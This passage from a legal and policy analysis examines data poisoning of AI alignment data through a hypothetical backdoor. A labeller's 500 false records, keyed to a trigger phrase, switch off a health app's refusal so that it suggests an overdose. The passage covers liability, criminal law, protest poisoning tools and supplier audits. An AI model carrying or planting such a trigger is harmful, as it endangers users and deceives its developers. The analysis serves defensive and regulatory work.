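Developers can also warn each other voluntarily. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A warning about poisoned data could contain only the file's hash, which would not reveal the trigger. But the hash would not match if another developer had received the records in a different order, or if the same worker had poisoned that developer's file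 separately. Finding those records would require the contractor's logs. Smaller companies outside the forum would also miss the warning.

### The case for and against reporting near misses

The strongest reason to require reports of near misses is that the data one developer catches can still cause a disaster at another. Deleting the 500 records protects only the company that found them. The Commission's draft guidance describes incident reporting partly as an early warning system that helps authorities spot harmful patterns, but reports can't give much warning about a backdoor if they're required only after it causes harm.

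Reports would also show how common the problem is, which regulators need to know before they demand expensive precautions. Even a few confidential reports a year would be better evidence than more experiments in which researchers poison their own models.

Aviation offers a precedent. EU law requires pilots, engineers and others to report occurrences that may represent a significant risk to safety, even if nobody was hurt, and it restricts when these reports can be used to punish the people who make them. The comparison is imperfect, because most aviation mistakes are honest and a saboteur will not report the sabotage. But the saboteur's honest colleagues, such as reviewers and engineers, are in much the same position as an aircraft engineer who notices a cracked part.

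One objection is that developers would report too much. Suppose reviewers check 200 records from each of 1,000 workers and flag anyone with 20 or more errors. If honest workers get 5% of labels wrong, reviewers would flag about three of them by chance. They would catch a saboteur with an error rate of almost 10% only about half the time. If only one of the workers was a saboteur, most of the people reported because of this test would be innocent. Some automatic detectors would produce even more false alarms.

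A reporting duty on its own could also make poisoning harder to find, because developers might stop looking for it. A developer that searches its data carefully may have to disclose embarrassing problems that competitors or litigants could use against it, and it can avoid this by not searching. The reporting duty would work better alongside a firmer duty to check for tampering than the one in the Code.

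A duty to report anything that could have led to harm would be very broad, because almost any flaw in a powerful model could lead to harm. It would invite the objection that Governor Kathy Hochul raised when she signed New York's RAISE Act. She said the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Detailed reports could also help attackers if leaked before other developers had repaired their models.

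These objections are strong against a duty to report every suspicion, but much weaker against a duty to report confirmed tampering. In the hypothetical case, 500 false labels that share a phrase and come from one worker's account are unlikely to be an accident. A developer could report the supplier, the file's hash and the affected dates in a page or two, and give the trigger only to officials and other affected buyers. Subtler attacks, such as a consistent preference for longer answers, would still go unreported because nobody could confirm they were deliberate.

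## Who is liable for the harm a poisoned model causes

If a poisoned model injures someone in the EU, the best claims will usually be against the company that sold the product and the company that developed the model. A new EU directive makes both liable even if they were careful. The directive may not cover the data supplier, because a file of preference records may not count as part of a product. The worker who altered the records is also liable and has probably committed a crime, but is unlikely to be able to pay much.

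Suppose a company builds a health app on the poisoned model and launches it in the EU under its own name in January 2027. A customer with back pain asks how to take more than the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. The app would normally refuse, but the question happens to contain the trigger phrase, so the app suggests a dose. The customer follows the advice and suffers liver damage.

| Possible defendant | Liability under the EU directive | Other legal routes | Main difficulty for the customer |
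|---|---|---|---|
| App company | Liable without fault, as manufacturer | Contract, negligence | Showing that the app was defective |
| Model's developer | Liable without fault, as maker of a component | Negligence | Showing that the model made the app defective |
| Data supplier | Unclear | Negligence | Showing that the data counts as a component |
| Worker | Probably none | Claim for deliberate harm | Finding the worker and collecting the money |

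The job applicant the recruitment tool left off the shortlist would have no claim under the directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Discrimination and purely financial loss are not enough on their own for a claim.

### The app and the model

The new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), treats software as a product whether people download it or use it online. The app company is the manufacturer because it sells the app under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and adds that they will be liable without fault for injuries but not for money the agent loses.

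The model is a component of the app, so if the model is defective, its developer is liable alongside the app company. The customer can claim the full amount from either company. If the developer is outside the EU, the customer can also claim from its importer or authorised representative. But if the developer released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity, only the app company is liable.

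### Whether a preference file is a component

The directive defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that is integrated into a product or connected to it, which seems to include a dataset. The preamble also says that services can count as components and gives the example of continuously supplying traffic data to a navigation system, so a data supplier is not automatically exempt.

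However, the preamble also excludes information and the content of digital files from the meaning of "product". It is unclear whether a component has to be a product, but the directive defines a manufacturer as someone who makes a product. The supplier could therefore argue that nobody is the "manufacturer" of a preference file. It could also argue that the developer never integrated the file's records into the model, because training used them to adjust the model's parameters and the app contains only the result.

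The supplier probably has the better argument for a file it sold once, though no court has had the chance to decide. The customer's lawyer could argue that the exclusion is meant for things people read or watch, since the preamble's examples include media files and e-books, and that a preference file exists only to shape how a machine behaves. But lawmakers made an exception for one kind of functional file, which controls a machine such as a 3D printer to make a physical object, and made none for training data.

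Whether the file is a component matters to the customer mainly if the app company and the developer are both insolvent. It matters more to the developer. If the file is a component, the developer can pay the customer and then seek a contribution from the supplier as another liable manufacturer. Otherwise, the developer has to rely mostly on its contract with the supplier.

### Whether a backdoor is a defect

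A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and any relevant cybersecurity requirements, and a security vulnerability can itself make a product defective. An app that normally refuses to suggest a dangerous dose but suggests one when the user includes an ordinary phrase is probably defective.

The app company could respond that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, but that would be a better defence for an occasional wrong answer than for a hidden rule that reliably switches off a safety measure. An on-screen warning would not be enough either, because a manufacturer can't make a defective product safe just by listing its dangers.

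The EU AI Act could also help the customer prove a defect. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Once Article 15 of the Act applies, a high-risk system without appropriate defences against data poisoning could be presumed defective. Breaching a voluntary standard does not create the presumption, but a court can still consider the breach.

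### Defences that would and would not work

The companies cannot reduce their liability to the customer by blaming the worker. Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer remains fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security vulnerability, so the same rule would apply if a criminal found the trigger and used it to hurt someone.

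The app company has a better defence in the customer's own behaviour. The customer asked how to exceed a maximum dose, and a court could treat that as fault and reduce or refuse compensation. This defence would be weaker if the customer had asked an innocent question and the backdoor had produced dangerous advice.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company itself knew. The poor performance of automatic detectors supports this defence. But each of the 500 records marks a harmful answer as better than a refusal, and a person who read them could see that, so the defect was discoverable even if finding it would have been expensive.

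The defence is stronger when the poison has no visible sign, as with the lists of numbers in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. But each published experiment makes it harder for the next developer to argue that nobody could have known. The relevant period can also extend beyond the launch, because a manufacturer that can still update its software still controls it.

### Getting and using the evidence

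The customer must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but doesn't have to show which records caused the backdoor. Asking the app the same question with and without the phrase might be enough to show the defect. Discovering that the phrase matters is harder, since the customer may only know that the app gave terrible advice.

The directive helps the customer in two ways. First, once the customer has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including a new document summarising complicated records. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document. Second, if the defendant refuses to disclose the required evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

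The second kind of help applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The customer then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the defendant has to disprove it. The preamble mentions claims that would otherwise require the customer to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

These rules require defendants to disclose evidence but leave disclosure by third parties to national law. The data supplier may hold the logs showing who wrote each label, and the customer might not be able to sue the supplier under the directive. A developer that deleted the preference records before the dispute could also say that it has nothing to disclose. A court might not accept this excuse if the law required the developer to keep the records, but the EU rules for general-purpose models require it to keep documentation, not datasets.

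### Where the directive applies

The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved this date forward by one day. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A large enough update can bring an old product under the new rules, and replacing an app's model might qualify if it created a risk the manufacturer had not foreseen.

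EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were late in preparing. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

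A country's delay in writing the directive into national law could affect the customer directly, because a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties. Courts there would have to apply the existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as they can.

The national laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could help claimants benefit from the presumptions. It is uncertain whether the directive allows this, since it generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

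The right to compensation can also expire before anyone discovers a backdoor's trigger. It normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive left open

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which it withdrew in 2025. According to the Council of the European Union, it would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof in claims based on fault. The withdrawal makes little difference to the injured customer, who does not have to prove fault. It matters more to those whose losses the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as a business that loses money on bad advice from a poisoned model. That business must prove carelessness under national law, usually without special help getting evidence.

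The rejected job applicant is somewhere in between. EU equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer once there are facts that suggest discrimination. But this only helps with a claim against the employer, and the applicant would need a separate legal basis for a claim against the model's developer.

Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive the proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force. The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules because its fines do not compensate anyone, though Kokalari is right that companies have many new rules to absorb.

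Reviving the old text would make fault easier to prove, but it would not define what a careful data supplier has to do.

### Negligence in the United States and the United Kingdom

Outside the EU, the customer may have to prove that someone was careless. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the four elements of negligence in US law: a duty of care, a breach of that duty through unreasonable conduct, an actual injury to the claimant, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. English law has a similar structure.

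The hardest question is what a reasonable developer would have done. *Unsettled Law* (2024) argues that a traditional American test, the Learned Hand formula, still fits harm from AI. In its usual form, failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a developer could review 200 records from each of ten labellers for $4,000 in total, and the review would catch a saboteur half the time. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotage that causes $10 million of harm, the review prevents an expected loss of $5,000, so skipping it is negligent. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the review prevents an expected loss of only $500, and skipping it is reasonable. Nobody has good evidence for either probability.

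Courts also look at what others in the industry do. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues observed in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) that there were no established standards for judging whether a developer had protected its system responsibly. A claimant can now point to the joint guidance from the NSA and its allies or to the UK government's code. These are voluntary, but a developer that ignored both would have to explain why its own approach was reasonable.

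Even a careless developer may not have legally caused the injury. If a careful review would have caught the saboteur only half the time, the customer would struggle to show that it would probably have prevented the harm. *Unsettled Law* adds a practical obstacle. Companies treat their methods as trade secrets, so outsiders don't know what they mean by "cleaning" their data.

In its defence, a developer could also argue that the labeller's sabotage broke the chain of causation between the developer and the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) discusses the same argument about a user who defeats a model's safeguards. The argument is weaker if a reasonable check should have guarded against this kind of sabotage. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that foreseeing a general kind of harm may be enough to establish a duty of care, but notes that this does not settle how to divide blame between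 several parties.

The customer might also try to hold the supplier responsible as the worker's employer. English law makes this difficult if the worker acted out of spite. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had leaked colleagues' payroll data in a personal vendetta. Many labellers are freelancers, which makes the argument harder still.

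The United States and Great Britain both have strict product liability, but whether it covers software is less certain than under the new EU directive. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim about the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. Great Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software that people download or use online.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by several US senators to widen liability by holding the makers and users of advanced models liable for misuse under both civil and criminal law.

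### Tracing the harm to particular records

The developer needs stronger evidence than the customer does if it wants the supplier to pay, because it has to connect the backdoor to the supplier's file. The most direct test is to correct the 500 labels, train the model again and see whether the backdoor disappears. The developer can do this only if it has kept the data and the training settings, and it could be very expensive for a large model. Siva Kumar and colleagues recommended in 2018 that developers design machine learning systems so that investigators can examine them after an attack, including by keeping appropriate logs.

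The result may still be ambiguous. Sanderson and colleagues found backdoors that worked only when both the example answers and the preference data were poisoned. If two suppliers had each delivered one of those datasets, each could show that its file did little harm alone. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, a backdoor appeared only after the researchers added clean data. Removing the clean data would have prevented the harm, but it would be absurd to blame its supplier.

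Sabotage without a trigger is harder to trace. If a model has become slightly more likely to give dangerous advice, thousands of honest mistakes could have contributed along with the false labels. The developer might prove that someone poisoned the file and still be unable to show that the poison caused a particular answer.

### What the supply contract decides

A contract can make the supplier pay without proof that it was careless, but much depends on the wording of the supplier's warranties (its promises about the data). Penningtons Law's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recommends warranties of data integrity and an explicit agreement on who is liable if the AI causes harm.

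The developer needs an unconditional promise from the supplier that nobody has deliberately falsified the records. A limit on the error rate may not cover sabotage. If the supplier promises that no more than 6% of the labels are wrong, and honest labellers get 5% wrong, the sabotage raises the file's error rate to only about 5.5% and doesn't break the promise. A promise that the supplier knows of no tampering would not help if the supplier was unaware of it. A careful supplier may refuse to give an unconditional promise, since it can't watch every labeller, or may charge more for the risk.

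The contract may also limit how much the developer can recover from the supplier. If the developer paid $500,000 for the records and the contract caps the supplier's liability at that price, the developer must pay at least $2.5 million of a $3 million claim itself. UK and US courts usually enforce such caps between businesses. In the UK, however, a cap in a company's standard terms may have to be reasonable, for example. Some US states do not enforce caps for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, though to prove deliberate wrongdoing the developer would have to show that the worker's intent counts as the supplier's.

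The cap only determines which company bears the cost, and doesn't affect the injured customer. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. UK law prevents a business from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

### Whether the labeller committed a crime

Unlike an ordinary hacker, the labeller had permission to open the records and enter labels. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) examined poisoning under two offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One is accessing a computer without permission or beyond what the permission allows. They argued that poisoning probably falls outside this offence if it is read narrowly, because the attacker does not get past any technical barrier. The Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading in *Van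 Buren v. United States* in 2021, so prosecutors would probably struggle to use this offence against the labeller.

The second offence is knowingly sending information or code and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. It covers both insiders and outsiders, and "damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program. Siva Kumar and colleagues concluded in 2020 that poisoning probably qualifies. Their example was an attacker who corrupted a live system through its feedback channel, but the same reasoning applies to the labeller. The supplier authorised the worker to submit labels, not to sabotage a model with them. The false labels impaired the integrity of the dataset before any training took place, which answers the worker's possible objection that the damage happened only when the developer chose to train on the file.

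The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to carry out an unauthorised act on a computer with intent to impair a program or the reliability of data. In 2006, in the case of a teenager who had sent millions of emails to a former employer's server, the High Court decided that the company's implied consent to receive emails did not extend to emails meant to disrupt its system. A court could similarly decide that permission to enter labels does not extend to labels meant to poison a model.

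Fraud may be easier to prove, because the worker accepted payment for honest judgements but submitted false ones. In the UK, dishonestly making a false statement to gain money is a crime under the Fraud Act 2006. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggested in 2018 that US prosecutors might add wire fraud to charges of computer crime.

These offences require intent or dishonesty, which protects workers who are merely careless. A harder case is a labeller who thinks the instructions are wrong and ignores them, for example by consistently preferring answers that refuse military requests. The labeller wants to change the model and knows the developer would object. If the labeller was open about it, dismissal seems more suitable than prosecution, but secretly falsifying hundreds of records looks much more like sabotage.

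A conviction would do little to compensate the injured customer. The worker may live in another country, and someone who earns a few dollars an hour could pay very little of a court order for millions of dollars.

### Poisoning as protest or self-defence

Some people openly poison data that AI companies take from the web. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in 2024, subtly alters an artist's images so that image generators trained on them learn the wrong associations. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* describes Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in an endless maze of pages and can feed them gibberish. Its creator began planning it after Facebook's crawler visited his site more than 30 million times.

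Futurism reported in January 2026 that a project called Poison Fountain gives website owners links they can hide in their pages to lead crawlers to poisoned datasets. The data includes code with deliberate errors. The organisers say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they consider AI a threat to humanity.

These projects mainly target text and images used for pre-training. They could also affect alignment data if a developer turned scraped code into example answers, or if the developer's agents visited poisoned pages while recording tasks.

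Site owners have a reasonable defence. They publish the material on their own servers, and crawlers collect it, sometimes against the site's instructions. Site owners generally have no duty to provide accurate training data to a company that never asked for permission or paid, and they bear the cost of the crawler's traffic. An artist who alters a picture before posting it has an even stronger case, because they have done nothing to anyone else's computer and the developer can leave the picture out.

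The opposing argument is that poisoning is intended to cause damage and can hurt bystanders. US law prohibits sending code or information in order to damage a computer, and it has no explicit exception for cases where the victim's software requested the page. Someone who only wants to stop a crawler can try to block it or slow it down. If poisoned code gets through a developer's filters, the people harmed could include a programmer who copies a faulty answer, or that programmer's customers, none of whom scraped anything.

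The purpose of each tool therefore matters. Nightshade protects particular images, and Nepenthes responds to crawlers on the owner's site, although the gibberish it serves them could affect a model that other people use. Poison Fountain is the hardest to defend as self-protection, because its stated aim is to damage AI systems in general. An organiser quoted by Futurism called it a weapon. Supporters could describe it as civil disobedience against a technology they think governments have failed to control, but that usually means accepting that they may be breaking the law.

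Court decisions on these tools are hard to find. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person intended damage and that a model was actually damaged. Damage is difficult to prove when a developer collects data from millions of sites. Poison Fountain's public statements would help prove intent but not damage.

The protest could also weaken the developer's defence if a user is injured. Under the EU directive, the protester's act would not reduce what the developer owes. In a negligence case, a developer that had read about Poison Fountain and kept scraping data without checking it would struggle to argue that poisoning was unforeseeable.

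## Auditing the companies that supply alignment data

A contract can make a data supplier pay compensation for sabotaged records, but usually only after a developer has trained on them. Inspections could catch some sabotage earlier, but no EU law on AI clearly gives anyone the right to inspect suppliers. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires written agreements with suppliers but might not cover datasets. The external checks in the Code of Practice cover the model and the developer's own security. Suppliers can obtain security certificates, but these are little evidence of whether their workers label honestly.

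### Who supplies the data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists Scale AI, Surge AI and Appen as specialised data vendors. Mercor, a newer vendor, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts for AI developers that need human judgement. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). In July 2026, Mercor was discussing an investment that would value it at $20 billion, double its valuation nine months earlier. Because one supplier can serve several leading developers, one dishonest worker or hacked account could affect several models.

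The developer usually has no contract with the people who produce the data. Scale AI, for example, has used independent contractors through two platforms it owns, Remotasks and Outlier. The platform has the worker's account details, the supplier has the contract with the developer, and the developer may see only a finished file. If the supplier subcontracts some of the work to a smaller firm, even the supplier may not know who wrote a given label.

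Competition between developers makes inspection more awkward. Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI in June 2025, when Scale also held confidential files from Google and xAI. A customer that could inspect everything at such a supplier would see its rivals' projects.

### Whether anyone has altered a supplier's data

The largest known security failure at a supplier seems to have been theft, not poisoning. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login credentials but was found and removed within hours. The supplier, Mercor, confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data,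 including source code and database records.

Unconfirmed reports suggested that the hackers had also reached customers' datasets. TechInformed reports that Mercor declined to say whether anyone had accessed, taken or misused customer or contractor data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

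None of these reports describes altered training data, but credentials that let an intruder copy a database may also let the intruder edit it. Mercor and its customers could rule out edits by comparing the current files with hashes or backups from before the attack, if they kept any. In August, Australian police arrested two alleged members of TeamPCP. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* reports that the charges against one of them include unauthorised modification of data. That charge is consistent with planting code in software, and there is no sign that it concerns training records.

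An earlier lapse at Scale AI was smaller but arguably closer to poisoning. Ticong (2025), in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, describes how Business Insider found confidential training materials in Google Docs that anyone could open and, in some cases, edit. If the editable files included labelling instructions, a stranger could have changed a rule that many workers followed, without editing any records, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

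Scale has also had trouble with its contractors. Futurism, citing internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that contractors flooded a Google project with "spam" for 11 months in 2023 and 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models, and many of the contractors who submitted it still got paid. They presumably wanted easy money and had no interest in changing Google's models. But if Scale paid for gibberish, it would probably also pay for 500 false labels that looked plausible.

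### Whether Article 25(4) covers a dataset

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the rule on suppliers applies to a third party that supplies an "AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" used or integrated in a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act.

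The list in Article 25 does not include datasets. Its original version, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25* page, did not include AI models either. When the EU amended the Act in July 2026, it added models but not data, so a supplier could argue that the omission of data was deliberate.

The argument for including data rests partly on Recital 88, which lists "model training, model retraining" among the purposes of the items that third parties supply. Commissioned labelling fits fairly easily, because it is a service. A ready-made file would be covered only if it counted as a component, which is as doubtful here as it is under the EU's product liability rules. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) treats companies that provide data as suppliers under Article 25(4) without discussing the omission. Article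 25(4) probably covers labelling services and may cover purchased files. A free public dataset would probably be exempt even if it counted as a component, because the article excludes components that anyone can obtain under an open-source licence.

Even on the broad reading, Article 25(4) might not help in the hypothetical case. The contractor sold its 100,000 records to the model's developer and has no contract with the recruitment company. Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers whose direct contract with the provider of a high-risk system concerns that system. The recruitment company would then ask the developer for information, and the developer would ask the contractor. This is more practical than expecting the recruitment company to find every upstream supplier, but Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely does not address the developer's request to the contractor.

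Even if the developer itself sold the recruitment tool, the contractor could still say that it had supplied data for a general model, not for a high-risk system. Schnurr would let suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and had accepted it.

The agreement might also contain too little to expose sabotage. Schnurr suggests that data suppliers support compliance with Article 10 by describing their quality checks, management practices, known gaps and any available quality measurements. A supplier could describe all of this without revealing which worker wrote which label. "Technical access" could include visiting the labelling platform or searching its logs, but the article does not explicitly give the provider a right to audit.

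Schnurr proposes that the more an input affects a system's risks, the more information the provider should be able to request about it. By that standard, providers should be able to request a lot of information about alignment data, since a few hundred records can change what a model refuses to do. The AI Office could settle some of these questions in the voluntary contract terms that Article 25 allows it to publish, for example by including an audit clause. None of this will matter for recruitment tools until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

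### What the Code's external checks examine

The Code of Practice provides for two kinds of outside review for models with systemic risk. Neither requires anyone to visit a data supplier.

Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluators to test the model. A developer can skip this testing if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the developer searched early enough but could not find qualified evaluators. Even if the evaluators see some of the training data, they have no duty to find out how the supplier chose its workers or reviewed their labels.

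Appendix 4.5, on the developer's security, calls for regular independent reviews only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate. It also calls for simulated attacks on the developer's network and buildings, and for periodic tests of staff integrity. A developer could extend these tests to its suppliers, but the contractor has not signed the Code and could refuse unless its contract required it to cooperate.

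Developers must provide secure channels for third parties to report security problems. A reviewer at the supplier who suspected a colleague could use one to warn the developer directly, but someone would have to tell the supplier's staff that the channel exists.

### What a certificate covers

Many companies ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate instead of inspecting them. In a genuine SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent accounting firm examines whether a company's controls worked over a set period, as ComplianceHub explains. The audit always covers security, but processing integrity, which concerns whether a system handles data completely and accurately, is optional. A labelling company could have the auditor test its review process as part of processing integrity, or leave that category out and still have a SOC 2 report to show customers.

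ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to the subject because it covers how an organisation manages AI, including the quality and origin of data. But auditors certify the company's management system rather than its datasets. They check whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them, and normally do not relabel a sample of records to verify the workers' labels. The company also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers.

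In the hypothetical case, the labeller logs in with a valid account, works on an assigned task and chooses the wrong answer, all without any access control failing. A certificate would be more relevant to the Mercor breach, where outsiders used stolen credentials, but it could not guarantee safety there either.

*Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reports that on 25 March, just after the attack, LiteLLM's website still advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications obtained through a start-up called Delve. In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower called deepdelver alleges that the start-up fabricated evidence and relied on auditors who approved reports without proper checks. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that the project is renewing its certifications through another firm, Vanta. Even if the allegations are false, a developer that accepts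 a certificate should find out who did the audit and what they tested.

### What a random sample can find

An auditor who wants to examine the labels themselves will usually start with a random sample. If 0.5% of the records are altered, the chance that a sample of n records includes at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.995^n

A sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including an altered record, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every altered record they see. If they recognise only a fraction r of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

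P = 1 − (1 − 0.005 × r)^n

| Records reviewed | Chance that the sample includes an altered record | Chance of recognising one, if reviewers recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 78% | 14% |
| 600 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |
| 6,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

If reviewers recognise only one in ten poisoned examples, the auditor needs a sample ten times larger to be as confident as if they recognised every one. Reviewers should do much better than that in the hypothetical case, but subtler poison could easily be that hard to recognise.

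Catching one altered record is also not enough to reveal sabotage, because on its own it looks like an ordinary mistake. The auditor needs to catch at least two to notice that they share a phrase. In a sample of 600 records, the chance of catching two or more is about 80% if reviewers recognise every altered record, but only 4% if they recognise one in ten.

The auditor also has to sample the right file. Suppose the contractor produces 10 million records a year for all its customers. The 500 altered records are 0.005% of that total, and a sample of 600 drawn from all 10 million has only a 3% chance of including any of them. An annual audit of a supplier could easily miss sabotage that a check of each delivery would catch.

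### Checks that find more

Duplicate labelling is probably the best routine check. The supplier gives some pairs to a second worker, who can't see the first verdict, and counts how often the two disagree. Suppose the saboteur labelled 10,000 records, including the 500 altered ones, and the supplier duplicates a tenth of everyone's work. If honest workers make independent mistakes on 5% of records, an honest worker would have about 95 disagreements in 1,000 duplicated records, and the saboteur would have about 138. An honest worker would rarely exceed 120 by chance.

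This requires 10,000 extra labels for a dataset of 100,000. It works less well on matters of taste, where honest people often disagree. If they disagreed on a quarter of ordinary pairs, the honest worker would have about 250 disagreements and the saboteur about 285, a difference that would be hard to distinguish from chance among hundreds of workers. Two saboteurs who labelled the same pairs could also agree with each other.

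Planted test items are usually used to check workers, but an auditor can use them to check the supplier's reviewers. The auditor secretly adds 50 poisoned records to a batch, waits for the normal review, and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch five, r in the formula above is about 0.1, and the auditor can work out how large a sample to take. The auditor must then remove every planted record before anyone trains on the data.

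Software can also search the entire dataset for phrases that coincide with a change in one worker's verdicts. In the hypothetical case, the trigger phrase would stand out because the worker's verdicts on harmful requests reverse whenever it appears. Among thousands of phrases, a few will show a pattern by chance, but chance would not explain 500 reversed verdicts. The search takes little effort once the records include worker identifiers, and is much weaker without them. It could still miss a trigger that has no fixed wording, such as a topic or a writing style.

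An auditor can confirm a suspicion by training one small model on all the data and another without the suspect's records, then comparing how they respond to the suspicious phrase. Both runs should use the developer's merged data, since Clarke and colleagues found poison that worked only after they added clean records. A supplier cannot run this test alone because it does not have the rest of the data. If the two models behave alike, that is only weak evidence of safety, because the developer may train its real model differently.

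### Proposals for overseeing suppliers

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that both data vendors and developers disclose their pre-training and post-training datasets to a government auditor or another outside evaluator, along with information about the data's sources, its composition and how they filtered it. To spare smaller companies, this requirement would initially apply only above a spending threshold for training frontier models.

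The proposal would give an auditor much more information than the EU's documentation form does. The auditor could search all 100,000 records and see whether the same contractor had sold them to other developers. But it does not specifically require vendors to identify who wrote each record, and a company that cheaply fine-tuned an existing model would probably fall below the threshold.

Two of the paper's other proposals fit sabotage less well. The first would require vendors to verify their customers' identities, which could help keep dangerous datasets from malicious buyers but would not expose a malicious worker. The second would require vendors to protect datasets from theft and tampering with encryption, access controls and security audits, which would help against an intruder but not against a labeller with a valid account. The paper's three-phase plan puts these security duties last,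 and only "if necessary". That order makes sense if the main worry is dangerous content in training data. For poisoning, it would be better to start with security and records of who changed the data.

EU financial law offers a model of direct supervision. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, European supervisors can designate technology companies as critical to the financial sector. They designated 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervisors can demand documents from these companies and inspect their premises. If a company does not cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. Banks' contracts for important technology services must also give the banks and their supervisors the right to inspect and audit the provider.

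Several AI developers depend on a few data suppliers, much as many banks depend on a few cloud providers. A similar law could require audit rights in every supply contract for models with systemic risk, and let the AI Office inspect the largest suppliers itself. But financial supervisors mostly examine security and whether services will keep running. Inspectors of a labelling company would also have to judge whether people had made honest choices, and would need definite rules to check against, such as those in China's annotation standard. A developer can also probably replace a failed labelling company more easily than a bank can move to another cloud, which weakens the case for such close supervision.

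### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

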